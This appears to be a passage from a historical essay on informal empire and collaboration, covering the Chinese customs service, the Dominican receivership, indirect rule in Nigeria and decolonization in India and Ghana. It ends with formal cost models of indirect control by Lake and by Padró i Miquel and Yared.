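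Lampson thought Maze disloyal to Britain and spent most of 1928 trying to keep him out. In October the Nanjing government recognized Edwardes as acting head, but it made Maze his deputy and forbade Edwardes to punish him. In December Edwardes tried to send Maze on leave and retire him, without telling Lampson first. The British Foreign Office was negotiating over tariffs and would not risk the talks to support Edwardes, who resigned at the end of the month. Maze became Inspector General in January 1929 and swore loyalty to the Guomindang as well as to the Chinese people.

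Outside powers often dealt with an uncooperative ruler by promoting a more willing rival. Here a Chinese government did the same to Britain. An ambitious Briton was available, so it didn't need to promote a Chinese candidate, which might have alarmed creditors and disrupted its main source of income.

China recovered control of its tariff at about the same time. The treaties had kept duties at around 5 per cent of the value of goods and barred China from raising them without foreign consent. In July 1928 the United States agreed to give up this restriction, and Britain did the same in December. The new tariff came into force on 1 February 1929. By Brunero's figures, customs revenue rose from 128 million Chinese dollars in 1928 to 238 million in 1929 and 385 million in 1931. New duties on trade between Chinese ports added to the 1931 figure, but receipts from import duties had already more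 than doubled in the first year.

Control over staffing came more slowly. Edwardes had stopped recruiting foreigners in February 1927 because the service's future was uncertain. Maze persuaded the Nanjing government to let him hire some again, mostly for junior outdoor jobs. But the government wanted Chinese officials in senior posts, and in 1929 the service began to promote them. It also sent Chinese employees abroad to study foreign customs systems.

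The Chinese government first recovered the power to choose the service's chief, then to set the tariff, and only gradually filled the higher ranks with Chinese citizens. It kept paying the foreign loans secured on the customs, so creditors had little reason to resist. In some years, more than a third of government spending still went to foreign and domestic debt.

War broke up the service before this process had finished. In 1932 the government that Japan had installed in Manchuria seized the customs houses there. After Japan invaded the rest of China in 1937, Maze ignored orders to move to the wartime capital, Chongqing, and tried to hold the service together from occupied Shanghai. Horowitz calls Maze's compromises with the Japanese a disaster. When Japan went to war with Britain and the United States in December 1941, the pro-Japanese government in Nanjing dismissed Maze. Kishimoto Hirokichi,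 a Japanese customs official, took charge of the service in the occupied areas.

The Nationalists rebuilt their own service under an American, Lester Little, with Ding Guitang as his deputy. Ding was the first Chinese to share in its leadership. Little followed the defeated Nationalists to Taiwan in 1949 and resigned in 1950. Ding stayed on the mainland and worked for the Communist government for a time. A University of Cambridge summary of van de Ven's history of the service dates its final collapse to 1952, after the Communists had purged its staff.

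### Whom did it serve?

John Fairbank, an American historian of China, described the Customs as the most striking modern example of "synarchy", joint administration by Chinese and foreigners. Brunero explains that Fairbank found earlier examples in Chinese history. He saw employing foreign inspectors as a compromise that let the Qing court limit and watch the newcomers. Lay's dismissal and Hart's deference to the Zongli Yamen fit this description well. The years after 1911 fit it much less well, because Aglen could then withhold the government's own revenue. Fairbank himself thought synarchy broke down under the Republic.

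Brunero, whose book focuses on the Republic, regards the service as an essentially imperial institution through which Britain could put pressure on Chinese governments. Robert Bickers, a historian of the British in China, also treats it as part of Britain's informal empire. He found an imperial mentality among the British residents of the treaty ports, where customs commissioners were leading figures. Aglen's staffing policy supports the view that the service was imperial. By the 1910s many Chinese had the education and languages for senior posts, but he chose not to recruit or promote them.

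Maze is a less reliable witness. Brunero quotes him calling the Customs an "outpost of British Empire" and relies partly on his papers. But according to Horowitz, Bickers has shown that Maze carefully pruned his archives to link himself with his uncle, Hart, and present Hart as a great friend of China. Maze had to convince both the Chinese government and the British that he served them, so his statements about loyalty are weak evidence.

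Van de Ven, who helped organize the service's archives in Nanjing, argues that the Customs should not be seen only as foreign, because it was part of the Chinese bureaucracy and helped keep the country together at critical moments. He notes that even Chinese historians who associate it with imperialism praise its honesty. When war began in 1937, Maze was in London for the coronation of George VI, and Kishimoto passed on his Chinese superior's orders to customs staff, including Japanese staff, who were dealing with Japan's invasion.

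Van de Ven is right that hardly any national institution besides the Customs Service kept working across the warlords' territories. But foreign creditors also needed a single customs service, because they had lent against the revenue of the whole country. The officials' honesty doesn't show who benefited either, because a scrupulous official could collect debts for foreigners as easily as taxes for his own government.

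The best guide to whose interests the service served is where the money went and who could give orders about it. Until 1895 the service mainly helped the Qing government, while making trade easier for foreigners. The indemnities then gave foreign creditors a growing claim on customs revenue. From 1911 to 1927 the service put the creditors first and the Beijing government second, and Aglen could defy his employer for years at a time. After 1929 the service again largely carried out the policy of the Chinese government, now in Nanjing, although the foreign debts remained. No single description covers all these periods, but Brunero and Bickers are most convincing about the years when the service held the money and the Chinese government was too weak to direct the service.

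### Why it didn't lead to annexation

In the autumn of 1911 the Qing government could no longer deliver what the foreign powers wanted. Its officials had fled the ports, and it was losing the provinces that supplied the revenue. This was a breakdown of collaboration in Robinson's sense. The powers responded by giving more authority to the Customs Service, which foreigners already ran, and left the rest of the country to Chinese governments. Taking over one function was much cheaper than taking over the state, and it gave creditors most of what they needed.

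In a 1912 dispatch published by the Office of the Historian, an American diplomat warned that unchecked borrowing would soon bankrupt China and "compel foreign intervention". The Customs reduced that danger because repayment of the main foreign loans no longer depended on which Chinese faction was winning.

Regular payments can't be the whole explanation, because Egypt was also paying its creditors when Britain invaded in 1882. One difference was how much of the state foreigners controlled. In Egypt their control extended to the cabinet and the whole budget, whereas Hart's staff dealt with trade. Foreigners in China had no comparable control over the land tax or the army, and the Customs gave the Qing government new income to spend. The service became a target of nationalist anger mainly after it began holding the revenue for foreign creditors.

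China was also far too large for any European power to govern cheaply, and the powers were rivals, so none could have taken it without a quarrel with the others. Japan did conquer large parts of the country, but not by extending the authority of the Customs. In Manchuria, the customs houses changed hands only after Japanese soldiers had arrived.

### The Dominican receivership

The United States took charge of the Dominican Republic's customs in 1905 and eventually governed the country. The Dominican government owed more than $30 million, much of it to European creditors, and had stopped paying. President Theodore Roosevelt feared that European warships would seize its customs houses. Under a temporary agreement that began in April 1905, an American receiver collected the duties. He gave 45 per cent to the Dominican government and sent the rest to a New York bank for the creditors.

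A 1907 treaty kept the arrangement in place until the Dominican Republic had repaid a new loan of $20 million. The president of the United States appointed the receiver, and the Dominican government could not increase its public debt without American consent.

The receivership worked well at first. Revenue rose, creditors accepted less than they had claimed, and rebels could no longer pay for a revolt by capturing a customs house. Then in 1911 assassins killed President Ramón Cáceres, and several years of civil conflict followed. Dominican governments ran up unauthorized debts to pay for the fighting. The United States began to demand an American financial adviser with power over spending, and a police force under American command.

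In May 1916 the war minister, Desiderio Arias, rebelled against President Juan Isidro Jimenes, and American marines landed. Jimenes resigned. When his successor, Francisco Henríquez y Carvajal, refused the American demands, the receiver stopped paying the government its share of the customs revenue. Henríquez still refused, and in November an American naval officer, Harry Knapp, proclaimed a military government on the ground that the Dominicans had broken the treaty of 1907 by increasing their debt.

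Foreigners held the customs revenue during a civil war in both China and the Dominican Republic, so custody of the money does not by itself explain the occupation. But the Chinese government could dismiss its Inspector General, and did so in 1863 and again in 1927, when Aglen lost his post in a dispute with the government whose money he controlled. The Dominican government could not dismiss the receiver, who worked for the United States and could cut off its income on orders from Washington.

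The treaty's limit on borrowing made matters worse, much as the promise of good government had in Awadh. A Dominican government fighting a rebellion could hardly avoid borrowing, and each new debt gave the United States a legal reason to intervene.

Power mattered at least as much as these rules. The Dominican Republic had fewer than a million people and lay close to the sea routes to the new Panama Canal. The United States could occupy it with a few thousand marines, and no other power was likely to intervene, especially during the First World War. The two countries differed in so many ways that it is impossible to say whether the right to dismiss the receiver would have saved the Dominicans from occupation.

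Robinson's theory fits part of the Dominican case. Local governments had lost control, and the United States tried to work through two presidents before it took over. But Henríquez was willing to govern, and the Americans helped make his government unworkable by withholding its money. They gave up military rule in 1924 without annexing the country and continued to collect its customs until 1941.

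## Colonial rule through chiefs, and decolonization

After the United States took over the Dominican government in 1916, American naval officers ran the ministries themselves because Dominican politicians would not serve under them. European governments could not have done this in India or most of tropical Africa, because they sent so few officials that they needed local help as much after a takeover as before it.

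Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, counted barely 3,000 European administrators governing nearly 90 million people in the British, French and Belgian colonies of Africa in the late 1930s. The count includes officials in charge of provinces and districts but not doctors, engineers or the staff of central departments. Nigeria had one administrator for every 56,428 Africans, and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) had one for every 39,219. Kenya, where white settlers had taken much of the best land, had one for every 18,697. Niger, a French colony on the edge of the Sahara, had one for every 203,076.

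British officials were even scarcer in India than in Africa. The Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts, had about 1,300 members in 1939, and roughly two-fifths of them were Indians. British India had nearly 300 million people, or almost 400,000 for each British member. The comparison is rough because some of these men were judges or worked in government offices. Indians did nearly all the work below them.

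Britain ruled through chiefs as a matter of doctrine, while France claimed to govern more directly. Richens thinks the difference was smaller in practice, because France also had too few officials to govern alone. After conquering much of West Africa, the French tolerated slavery there because they depended on slave-owning African elites.

### Emirs and Residents in Northern Nigeria

Frederick Lugard, the British officer who developed the doctrine of indirect rule, conquered the Sokoto Caliphate between 1900 and 1903. This Muslim empire in what became Northern Nigeria consisted of emirates with their own tax collectors, district heads and Islamic judges. Lugard kept the emirs who submitted and replaced those who resisted, usually with their relatives. He posted British Residents to supervise the emirs, much as the East India Company had done at Indian courts.

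An emir's officials assessed and collected the taxes. Part of the money went to the colonial government and the rest to the emirate's treasury, which paid the emir, his judges and his police. Emirs lost their armies and could no longer raid for slaves, but they received a regular income and British support against rivals. Their subjects still dealt mostly with the officials they already knew.

The arrangement survived an early test in February 1906, when Muslim rebels at Satiru, a village near Sokoto, routed a British-led force while most of the colony's troops were far away. The Sultan of Sokoto could have joined the rebels, but he sided with the British and sent men to help, since the rebels rejected his authority too.

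Ruling through custom also turned some opposition inwards, as Africans fought one another over who was the rightful chief or who owned a piece of land. Richens quotes an official in the Gold Coast who reported in 1930 that disturbances there were invariably "faction fights". Another official complained that the invention of ancient traditions had become a "rural industry".

### Warrant chiefs and the Women's War

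Most Igbo and Ibibio communities in south-eastern Nigeria had no ruler like an emir. Elders, titleholders, age groups and women's associations shared authority within a village or a group of villages. British officials wanted to deal with one man in each place, so from about 1900 they gave selected men warrants to sit as judges in new "native courts" and recruit labour for roads. Some of these warrant chiefs had little standing at home, and many took bribes. In 1914 Lugard formally extended indirect rule to Southern Nigeria, according to BlackPast's *Aba Women’s Riots (November-December 1929)*.

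The government began to tax men in the south-east in April 1928. *Tax and Women* describes this as peaceful, but The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women’s War* mentions protests and disturbances in Warri Province, further west. In September 1929 Captain J. Cook, temporarily in charge of Bende Division, found the lists of taxpayers confusing and decided to collect information about women, children and livestock as well.

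At Oloko the warrant chief, Okugo, sent a teacher to do the counting. The teacher told a woman named Nwanyeruwa to count her goats, sheep and people, and the women of the area concluded that the government meant to tax them too. Many already helped their husbands pay, and the price of the palm products they sold was falling. They besieged Okugo's compound and demanded his cap, the badge of his office. *Igbo Women's War* credits the district officer with keeping the protest in Bende mostly peaceful by using the women's leaders, who, unlike the government's appointed chief, could control the crowd.

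In neighbouring Aba Division, a warrant chief's census taker knocked down a pregnant woman, who later miscarried. On 9 December women gathered in the chief's compound, and armed police killed two of them. The revolt spread across much of Owerri and Calabar provinces. Women wrecked native courts and looted European trading stores, and soldiers and police killed about fifty of them in all. Margery Perham, a British scholar of colonial administration, wrote that the trouble came just when the government was congratulating itself on introducing the tax. The American Historical Association's *Riot or Rebellion* reprints her account.

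The British then abolished the warrant chiefs and, according to *Warrant Chiefs, Africa*, set up courts modelled on precolonial institutions. When one set of intermediaries failed, they looked for better ones, as Robinson's theory predicts. The warrant chiefs had nevertheless lasted nearly thirty years with little authority of their own. British backing kept them in place while the government wanted labour and court fees, but not once it began to tax households and count their goats.

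### Running out of collaborators

In Robinson's view, colonial rule ended when the government ran out of collaborators. Until then it stayed in control by dividing its favours among chiefs, landlords, religious leaders and educated politicians, so that they never combined against it. Nationalists won by persuading enough of these groups to stop cooperating.

A colonial government could delay running out of collaborators by giving up some of its powers to win new ones, but then it had less to offer next time. Running out could therefore mean that nobody useful would work for the government, or that the only useful people would accept nothing less than independence.

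### India from 1937 to 1947

In 1919 Britain let elected Indian ministers run some departments of provincial government. Britain kept control of the central government, defence and finance, as *Myths of continuity and European exceptionalism* explains. Mohandas Gandhi led a mass campaign of non-cooperation, but it did not bring the system down. Darwin (2025), in *The Late Colonial State Revisited*, says this was partly because many Indian politicians saw advantages in working within it.

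The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, demanded complete independence in 1929. Britain replied with a 1935 act that gave elected ministers control of nearly all provincial government from 1937. Jawaharlal Nehru, a Congress leader, called the reforms a "charter for slavery". Many of his colleagues feared that provincial office would make their party forget independence, and British officials hoped it would. Congress took office anyway, and within two years it governed eight of the eleven provinces. In Madras, its chief minister jailed protesters under a law the British had used against Congress.

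Gallagher thought the reforms had worked well for Britain. According to Hack's summary of his argument in *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (2019), they drew Indians into local and provincial politics and left the British in charge of the money and the army. But Gallagher also thought that the more the government taxed and regulated, the more reason Indians had to organize against it, and the more collaborators it needed.

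In September 1939 the viceroy declared India at war without consulting its politicians, and the Congress ministries resigned. British rule continued without the cooperation of India's largest party. British governors ran most of the Congress provinces with their officials, while elected ministries stayed in office elsewhere, including Punjab and Bengal. In August 1942 Congress called on the British to quit India. The British arrested its leaders and used dozens of battalions to put down the revolt that followed. More than two million Indians volunteered for the army during the war.

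By 1946 the British could no longer rely on this help. Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied that February, police went on strike, and commanders doubted that Indian soldiers would suppress another Congress revolt. Britain had almost stopped recruiting British officials for India during the war. In elections that winter, most voters chose Congress or the Muslim League, which wanted a separate Muslim state, and neither party would help prolong British rule.

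India had also become expensive. Britain had agreed to pay most of the extra cost of modernizing the Indian army and using it abroad, and it ended the war owing India more than £1 billion. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned that holding India would take large reinforcements, which Clement Attlee's Labour government would not send. Nehru joined an interim government in September 1946, and India and Pakistan became independent in August 1947.

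Robinson's theory fits these last two years well. But in 1942, when the British could still suppress a revolt, they had already offered India self-government after the war. They did so partly because Japan was advancing on India and the United States was pressing Britain to win Indian support. The shortage of collaborators better explains why the British left so quickly than why they had promised to leave.

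### Development and the decline of the chiefs

In 1940 Parliament set aside £5 million a year for colonial development and welfare, and in 1945 it voted £120 million over ten years. Britain was short of dollars and food after the war, and wanted the colonies to produce more cocoa, vegetable oils and minerals. So many agricultural, veterinary and other experts arrived in Africa that the historians Anthony Low and John Lonsdale later called it a "second colonial occupation".

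These experts wanted farmers to terrace hillsides, keep fewer cattle and cut down diseased trees. Chiefs had to enforce these rules, often on people who expected no benefit from them, and lost followers by doing so. Chiefs who refused risked losing their posts. Darwin notes that colonial governors had long followed a golden rule of not threatening the interests of local elites, but after 1945 London ordered them to break it.

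Development also required people who could manage budgets, run clinics and persuade voters to accept new taxes. Most of them were teachers, clerks, traders and lawyers, whom the British had often kept out of local government in favour of chiefs. In 1947 the colonial secretary, Arthur Creech Jones, told the governors of Britain's African colonies to build up representative local councils. Educated politicians could organize whole towns and regions, but they wanted control of the central government in return.

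Bührer and colleagues argue that in the late nineteenth century a bureaucratic colonial state replaced chiefs and other traditional collaborators, and so lost touch with its subjects. They consider this loss of contact one of the main causes of decolonization. Their date is too early for much of British Africa, where officials were still trying to strengthen chiefs in the 1930s.

### The Gold Coast from 1948 to 1957

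The chiefs of the Gold Coast served the British but sometimes acted independently. In the 1930s they helped organize farmers who refused to sell cocoa to European firms. But after the Second World War the government ordered farmers to cut down cocoa trees infected with swollen shoot, a virus spreading through the farms, and chiefs who supported the campaign became unpopular. Imported goods were scarce and expensive, and in January 1948 a minor chief in Accra organized a boycott of European shops.

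On 28 February, police in Accra fired on former soldiers marching to petition the governor, killing three. Riots spread to other towns, and 29 people died. The government arrested six leaders of the United Gold Coast Convention, a party led mainly by lawyers and businessmen. They included its secretary, Kwame Nkrumah, who had studied in the United States and Britain. A commission of inquiry blamed wider political and economic grievances and recommended giving Africans a larger part in government.

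The governor then turned to the educated moderates. An all-African committee, in which lawyers and chiefs were prominent, drafted plans for a new constitution. Nkrumah thought the plans conceded too little. He founded the Convention People's Party in 1949, won over many young men with some schooling but few prospects, and went to prison after calling a general strike in January 1950.

In February 1951 Nkrumah's party won 34 of the 38 popularly elected seats. Councils of chiefs and an electoral college in the north chose another 37 members, so the governor, Sir Charles Arden-Clarke, might have tried to form a government without Nkrumah. Instead, he released Nkrumah from prison and made him leader of government business. The moderates and chiefs would have served in a government without Nkrumah, but they could not have kept order in the towns.

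For the next few years Nkrumah was a collaborator in Robinson's neutral sense. He accepted that British officials would at first keep the ministries of finance, justice and defence, while his party gained jobs, contracts and control of development spending. His government also resumed the compulsory felling of cocoa trees, which had done much to discredit the British. He became prime minister in 1952 and pressed steadily for independence.

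In 1954 Nkrumah held down the price paid to cocoa farmers when the world price was high. Farmers and chiefs in Asante, the main cocoa region, formed a movement that demanded a federal constitution and opposed early independence under him. Britain insisted on another election in 1956, which Nkrumah won with 71 of 104 seats, and Ghana became independent on 6 March 1957.

Britain therefore still had collaborators in the Gold Coast. One was very effective but wanted independence in return, and weaker ones in Asante might have let Britain stay longer. Robinson's claim that Britain ran out of collaborators holds here only in the looser sense that nobody but the strongest one could govern the whole country at a cost Britain would accept.

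### Crowds, costs and superpowers

Other historians give more credit to mass nationalism. Hack criticizes Gallagher for giving colonial pressure the smallest role in his explanation, and wonders whether this reduces colonial subjects to minor actors in their own decolonization. The small nationalist elites in Robinson's account could bargain because large numbers of people would strike, boycott or riot. Even after arresting Nkrumah, which wasn't very difficult, the British had trouble governing the voters who elected him while he was in prison.

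Fear of revolt mattered even where Britain had more troops. It had largely defeated the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya by 1956, yet in 1962 the colonial secretary told the cabinet that the threat of Mau Mau still hung "over everything" and that independence could not wait. Darwin adds that most governors had only small forces. Nyasaland, for example, normally had one battalion and a police force, both overwhelmingly African.

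Another explanation for decolonization is Britain's weakness. By Hack's figures, the Second World War consumed a quarter of its national wealth and turned it from a creditor into a large debtor. *Population Increase, Extralegal Appropriation, and the End of Colonialism* offers an economic model in which population growth in the colonies made it more rewarding to seize the profits of colonial companies, until the colonies became a net burden on the governments that ruled them.

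But in the late 1940s Britain's poverty made ministers hold on to Africa more tightly, because its cocoa and minerals earned dollars. Britain also kept conscription after the war and planned new federations in Africa, the Caribbean and South-East Asia. Weakness helps explain withdrawal only in combination with rising local resistance, which made the colonies more expensive to keep.

Darwin points out that before 1939 no outside government could do much about how Britain treated a colony. After 1945 the United Nations gave critics a place to speak publicly, and the Soviet Union competed for influence among nationalists. American officials thought nationalist governments would resist communism if the West offered them power in time. Britain needed American support, so it was risky to be seen repressing popular movements.

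Portugal is a difficult case for explanations of decolonization based on weakness or American pressure. It was much poorer than Britain and also depended on the Western alliance, but it fought to keep its African colonies until the army overthrew the government in 1974. The United States wanted to keep its bases in the Portuguese Azores and never forced Portugal to give up the colonies. Portugal was a dictatorship, so its leaders did not have to defend the cost of these wars at an election.

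Darwin finds it most plausible that nationalism, British politics and world politics acted on one another. According to Hack, Darwin treats the growing demands of collaborators as more a consequence than a cause of Britain's decline. The sequence in India suggests that these demands were both a cause and a consequence. Congress had withdrawn its cooperation before Japan's victories of 1941 and 1942, but this ended British rule only once the war had made Britain too weak to replace the lost help.

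### Independence as a return to informal control

In "The Imperialism of Decolonization" (1994), Robinson and Wm. Roger Louis argued that the United States had propped up the British Empire after the war and then helped turn it back into an informal one. American loans and aid kept Britain solvent from 1946. As the Cold War intensified, Washington often preferred British rule to the risk of communist gains, despite its dislike of colonialism. They called the post-war empire "more than British and less than an imperium" because it had become part of an Anglo-American coalition.

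Louis and Robinson argued that Britain and the United States gave up formal rule to keep friendly governments in power, replacing governors with aid, trade and military agreements. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, and American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw. Louis and Robinson thought this showed how much Britain's remaining influence depended on American consent. Their argument reversed the 1953 sequence from influence to rule. In their account, Britain returned to influence because rule had become too expensive.

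According to Times Higher Education's *The emperor of imperialism*, the historian Max Beloff considered "informal empire" a contradiction in terms because the core of empire was governance. He also thought it "a very curious perspective" to see American wealth and power as regenerating an imperial system. The first objection is about definitions, but the second raises a question of fact, since an ally's money can preserve a government's influence or replace it.

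Britain had already tried something similar in Egypt, where it recognized independence in 1922 but kept troops in Cairo and insisted that Egyptian foreign policy conform to its own. Darwin reports that in 1935 the British high commissioner warned the king that he would lose his throne if he appointed an unfriendly government, and the king replied, "J'accepte." Britain's control was informal, but it depended on having soldiers near the palace.

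After 1945 Britain seldom kept that much power. It hoped that independent India would help defend Asia, but India refused, and Britain had to settle for India's membership of the Commonwealth and cooperation on economic aid. Burma did not even join the Commonwealth. Nigeria signed a defence agreement in 1960 and ended it in 1962 after protests at home. Ghana at first kept many British officials and a British commander of its army, but Nkrumah dismissed the commander in 1961 and sought Soviet aid. Britain withdrew from Aden in 1967 without a friendly government to hand over to, and its enemies took power.

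Britain did better in Malaya and the Persian Gulf. Malaya became independent in 1957 under conservative leaders who wanted British help against a communist insurgency. They allowed British troops to stay and protected the British companies that owned rubber estates and tin mines. In the Gulf, local rulers relied on British protection until 1971. These governments shared enemies with Britain, so their cooperation does not prove that Britain controlled them.

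Louis and Robinson have a stronger case in British Guiana, although the United States gained most of the influence there. Cheddi Jagan, a Marxist, won the 1961 election, and the Kennedy administration pressed Britain not to grant independence while Jagan was in office. Britain changed the voting system to proportional representation, and Jagan lost office in 1964. The colony became independent under his rival two years later.

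France kept more control over its former African colonies than Britain did. Most continued to use a currency that France guaranteed, and many had French advisers and French troops. In February 1964 French soldiers restored the president of Gabon shortly after his own army overthrew him. The month before, Britain had put down an army mutiny in Tanganyika at its president's request, but it did not gain similar control over his government. He replaced the British-trained army with a new one and broke off relations with London in 1965.

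## The costs of ruling and of not ruling

In 1964 France sent soldiers to put a friendly president of Gabon back in office. In 1967 Britain left Aden, and Britain's enemies took power there. In both places, the local allies of the outside power could no longer hold the country by themselves. Robinson's theory explains why France and Britain each had to decide what to do, but not why they decided differently. Political scientists and economists have studied that choice by asking what each form of control costs.

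### Opportunism and governance cost

David Lake, an American political scientist, took this approach from economists who study why firms make some parts themselves and buy others. A supplier may raise its price once it knows that the firm can't easily buy elsewhere. The firm can prevent this by buying the supplier, but then it must also manage the supplier's factory.

Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, argued that states face a similar choice in their security relations. These range from alliances, where each partner keeps its freedom of action, to empires, where one state has the right to make most of the decisions that an agreement leaves open. Tighter control gives the subordinate partner fewer chances to behave opportunistically, which reduces the dominant state's expected losses from opportunism. But it also raises governance costs, because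 the dominant state has to supervise, administer and coerce more. The dominant state should choose the form of control that minimizes the sum of these losses and costs.

Lake compared American relations with Western Europe after the Second World War with Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. Wikisum's *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, study notes on his article, summarizes his explanation of Soviet policy. Moscow's new allies mostly feared it more than they feared the West, so they were likely to defect. Controlling them also placed little burden on Moscow, because its army had already occupied these countries while fighting Germany and it extracted considerable resources from them until 1956. The Soviet Union therefore built an informal empire, while the United States settled for an alliance.

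This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Both costs pushed the Soviet Union towards tight control, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered. East Europeans also had more reason to fear Moscow once it controlled them, so the risk of defection was partly a result of the tight control it was supposed to explain.

In *Entangling Relations* (1999), Lake applied the argument to twentieth-century American foreign policy and added to it the gains that partners make by pooling their efforts. According to John Ikenberry's review of Lake's later book, *Hierarchy in International Relations*, Lake came to see hierarchy as a bargain in which the dominant state provides order, security and governance, and the subordinate state complies. In "Escape from the State of Nature", Lake found that states in such relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defence than other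 states do. That fits a bargain of obedience for protection, though a state might also spend little on defence because it has no choice.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that an outside power has interests worth 100 in a country, which it will lose if its collaborators defect. For each form of control,

*expected cost = chance of defection × stake + governance cost*

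If the stake is worth 100, indirect control has an expected cost of 40, because it costs 10 to run and carries a 0.3 chance of defection (0.3 × 100 + 10). Direct rule reduces the chance of losing the stake to 0.05 but costs 60 to run, so its expected cost is 65 (0.05 × 100 + 60). If the power leaves, it spends nothing on governance but loses the whole stake, a cost of 100.

| Situation | Indirect control | Direct rule | Leaving | Cheapest choice |
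|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 100, collaborators fairly reliable | 40 | 65 | 100 | Continued indirect control |
| Stake of 100, chance of defection rises to 0.9 | 100 | 65 | 100 | Takeover |
| Stake of 50, chance of defection rises to 0.9 | 55 | 62.5 | 50 | Withdrawal |
| Stake of 100, collaborators fairly reliable, direct rule costs only 30 to run | 40 | 35 | 100 | Takeover |

The same breakdown leads to takeover when the stake is 100 and to withdrawal when it is 50. Gallagher and Robinson wrote in 1953 that Britain ruled "when necessary", which allows for this difference only loosely. In the last row, the power takes over because governing costs less, although its collaborators are as reliable as before. A telegraph line, a supply of trained local clerks or cheap AI labour could each reduce that cost.

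Direct rule beats indirect control whenever

*(reduction in the chance of defection) × stake > (increase in governance cost)*

With a stake of 100, takeover becomes worthwhile once the chance of defection under indirect control exceeds 0.55, well before collaboration has collapsed. Takeover is never worthwhile with a stake of 50, because indirect control would cost the power 60 even if collaborators were certain to defect, while direct rule would cost 62.5.

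A larger stake alone can also lead to takeover. If the chance of defection stays at 0.3, direct rule becomes cheaper once the stake passes 200. A new canal or a distant war might raise the stake that far, as the fighting in the Philippines may have done for Hawaii.

The power might also look for new collaborators. If it can restore the old reliability after a breakdown by spending 20 to put someone else in office, indirect control costs 60 in total, slightly less than direct rule, and the country keeps its independence. If a replacement costs more than 25, takeover is cheaper. This matches Robinson's prediction that outside powers annex only when they can't find another partner, except that here a partner may be available but too expensive.

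A takeover can therefore happen because collaborators become less reliable, the stake grows or administration becomes cheaper, and the takeover alone does not show which of these changed. A foreign rival may offer to become the collaborators' new patron, which makes them more likely to defect, or threaten to shut the imperial power out of the country permanently, which raises the stake.

### Supporting one faction

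The example treats the collaborators as a single party that is more or less reliable. Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024) divides the subordinate country into a faction that wants roughly what the dominant state wants and an opposition that doesn't. The dominant state helps the faction stay in power, and the faction adopts policies the dominant state prefers.

Lake (2020), in *How to Run an Empire*, a set of slides for the project, put this in a simple model. Policy lies on a scale from 0, the opposition's ideal, to 1, the dominant state's ideal, and the allied faction's ideal lies somewhere between. Without outside help, the result depends on the effort the faction puts into politics (π) and the competence of its leader (λ):

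*policy without outside support = λ × π*

*policy with outside support = λ × (π + γ)*

Here γ is the dominant state's governance cost. Part of it goes to helping the faction suppress the opposition, and part pays the faction to go further than it would like.

The leader's competence multiplies the value of the outside support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the faction's effort is 0.5 and the outside support is 0.25. A leader with a competence of 0.8 would reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with support. A leader with a competence of 0.4 would go from 0.2 to 0.3, so the dominant state would gain half as much for the same money. It would then have a good reason to replace the leader if it could do so cheaply.

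Lake uses this to explain differences between regions. In the Caribbean and Central America between 1898 and 1932, the United States could easily fight and replace leaders, who were often not very competent. The model predicts indirect rule with frequent changes of leader and occasional use of force. In Western Europe after 1945, the allied parties were strong and well led, wanted much the same things as Washington, and would have been hard to replace. Lake contrasts Adolfo Díaz, twice president of Nicaragua, with Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany. A small allied faction has to govern autocratically, and many people regard the outside power's influence as illegitimate, whereas a large faction can win elections, so the relationship looks voluntary.

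The model also helps with the dispute about Argentina. Lake uses the term "domestic rule" for cases where the faction wins without outside support and its policy already suits the stronger state. That state has less to gain from intervening as the faction's strength increases and their preferences become closer. Argentine landowners protected British investors largely for their own reasons, so most British influence there before 1914 would count as domestic rule, which is close to what Ferns and Thompson concluded.

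Lake's model doesn't include permanent direct rule. The dominant state chooses between domestic rule, which leaves the country to its own politics, indirect rule, and coercion. Lake's examples of coercion are temporary military occupations, in the Caribbean and in Germany and Japan after 1945, so the model fits the American occupation of the Dominican Republic better than the annexation of Awadh or Hawaii. Lake writes that indirect rule is more likely where governance costs are low and large specific assets are at risk, meaning assets the dominant state couldn't easily replace elsewhere, such as a canal or a naval base. This claim compares indirect rule mainly with domestic rule.

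Fordham, reviewing the book, finds its account persuasive and lists ways indirect rule can become a burden on the dominant state. The ally may need a lot of help to stay in power, or may drag that state into its own quarrels. Outside support also makes the opposition worse off and turns it against the foreigners. Robinson and Gallagher saw something similar in Egypt, where each foreign effort to uphold the khedive lost him more supporters. The outside power's attempts to keep control can therefore raise the chance of defection, which the worked example treats as fixed.

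The regional comparison is a loose test, because Lake already knew the outcomes when he rated costs and competence as high, moderate or low. Fordham also thinks that the book's case studies show processes other than indirect rule, and that people resisted American power in very different ways.

### Punishing a collaborator

An outside power may also be unable to tell how hard its collaborator is trying. Padró i Miquel and Yared model this problem in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012). In their model, a ruler relies on a local agent to prevent disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion. The agent is better at this than the ruler, but prevention takes effort that the agent would rather avoid and the ruler can't observe. Effort makes large disturbances less likely but not impossible, so after a riot the ruler doesn't know whether the agent was negligent or unlucky.

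In each period, the principal can leave the job to the agent or intervene and do it himself. If he intervenes, he also decides how much force to use. Padró i Miquel and Yared use the term "direct control" for intervention with only as much force as the job requires. Using more force hurts the agent and adds to the principal's burden without making disturbances less likely.

If the two dealt with each other only once, the agent would make no effort, and the principal, expecting this, would choose direct control. When they expect to keep dealing with each other, they can both do better. The agent works hard because a large enough disturbance will bring in the army. When that happens, the army uses more force than it needs to restore order and leaves after a while, and the agent goes back to work.

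The punishment has to be temporary because the principal can't bind himself. If he could, he would threaten to punish the agent for ever, since that would deter negligence best. But nobody would believe the threat, because permanent direct control with less force would suit him better. He is willing to pay for excessive force only if the agent will cooperate again afterwards, and the more force he uses, the sooner cooperation has to resume. The best level of force, *i\**, satisfies

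*A ÷ g′(i\*) = [(πₚ − πₐ)χ + A·i\*] ÷ [g(i\*) − η]*

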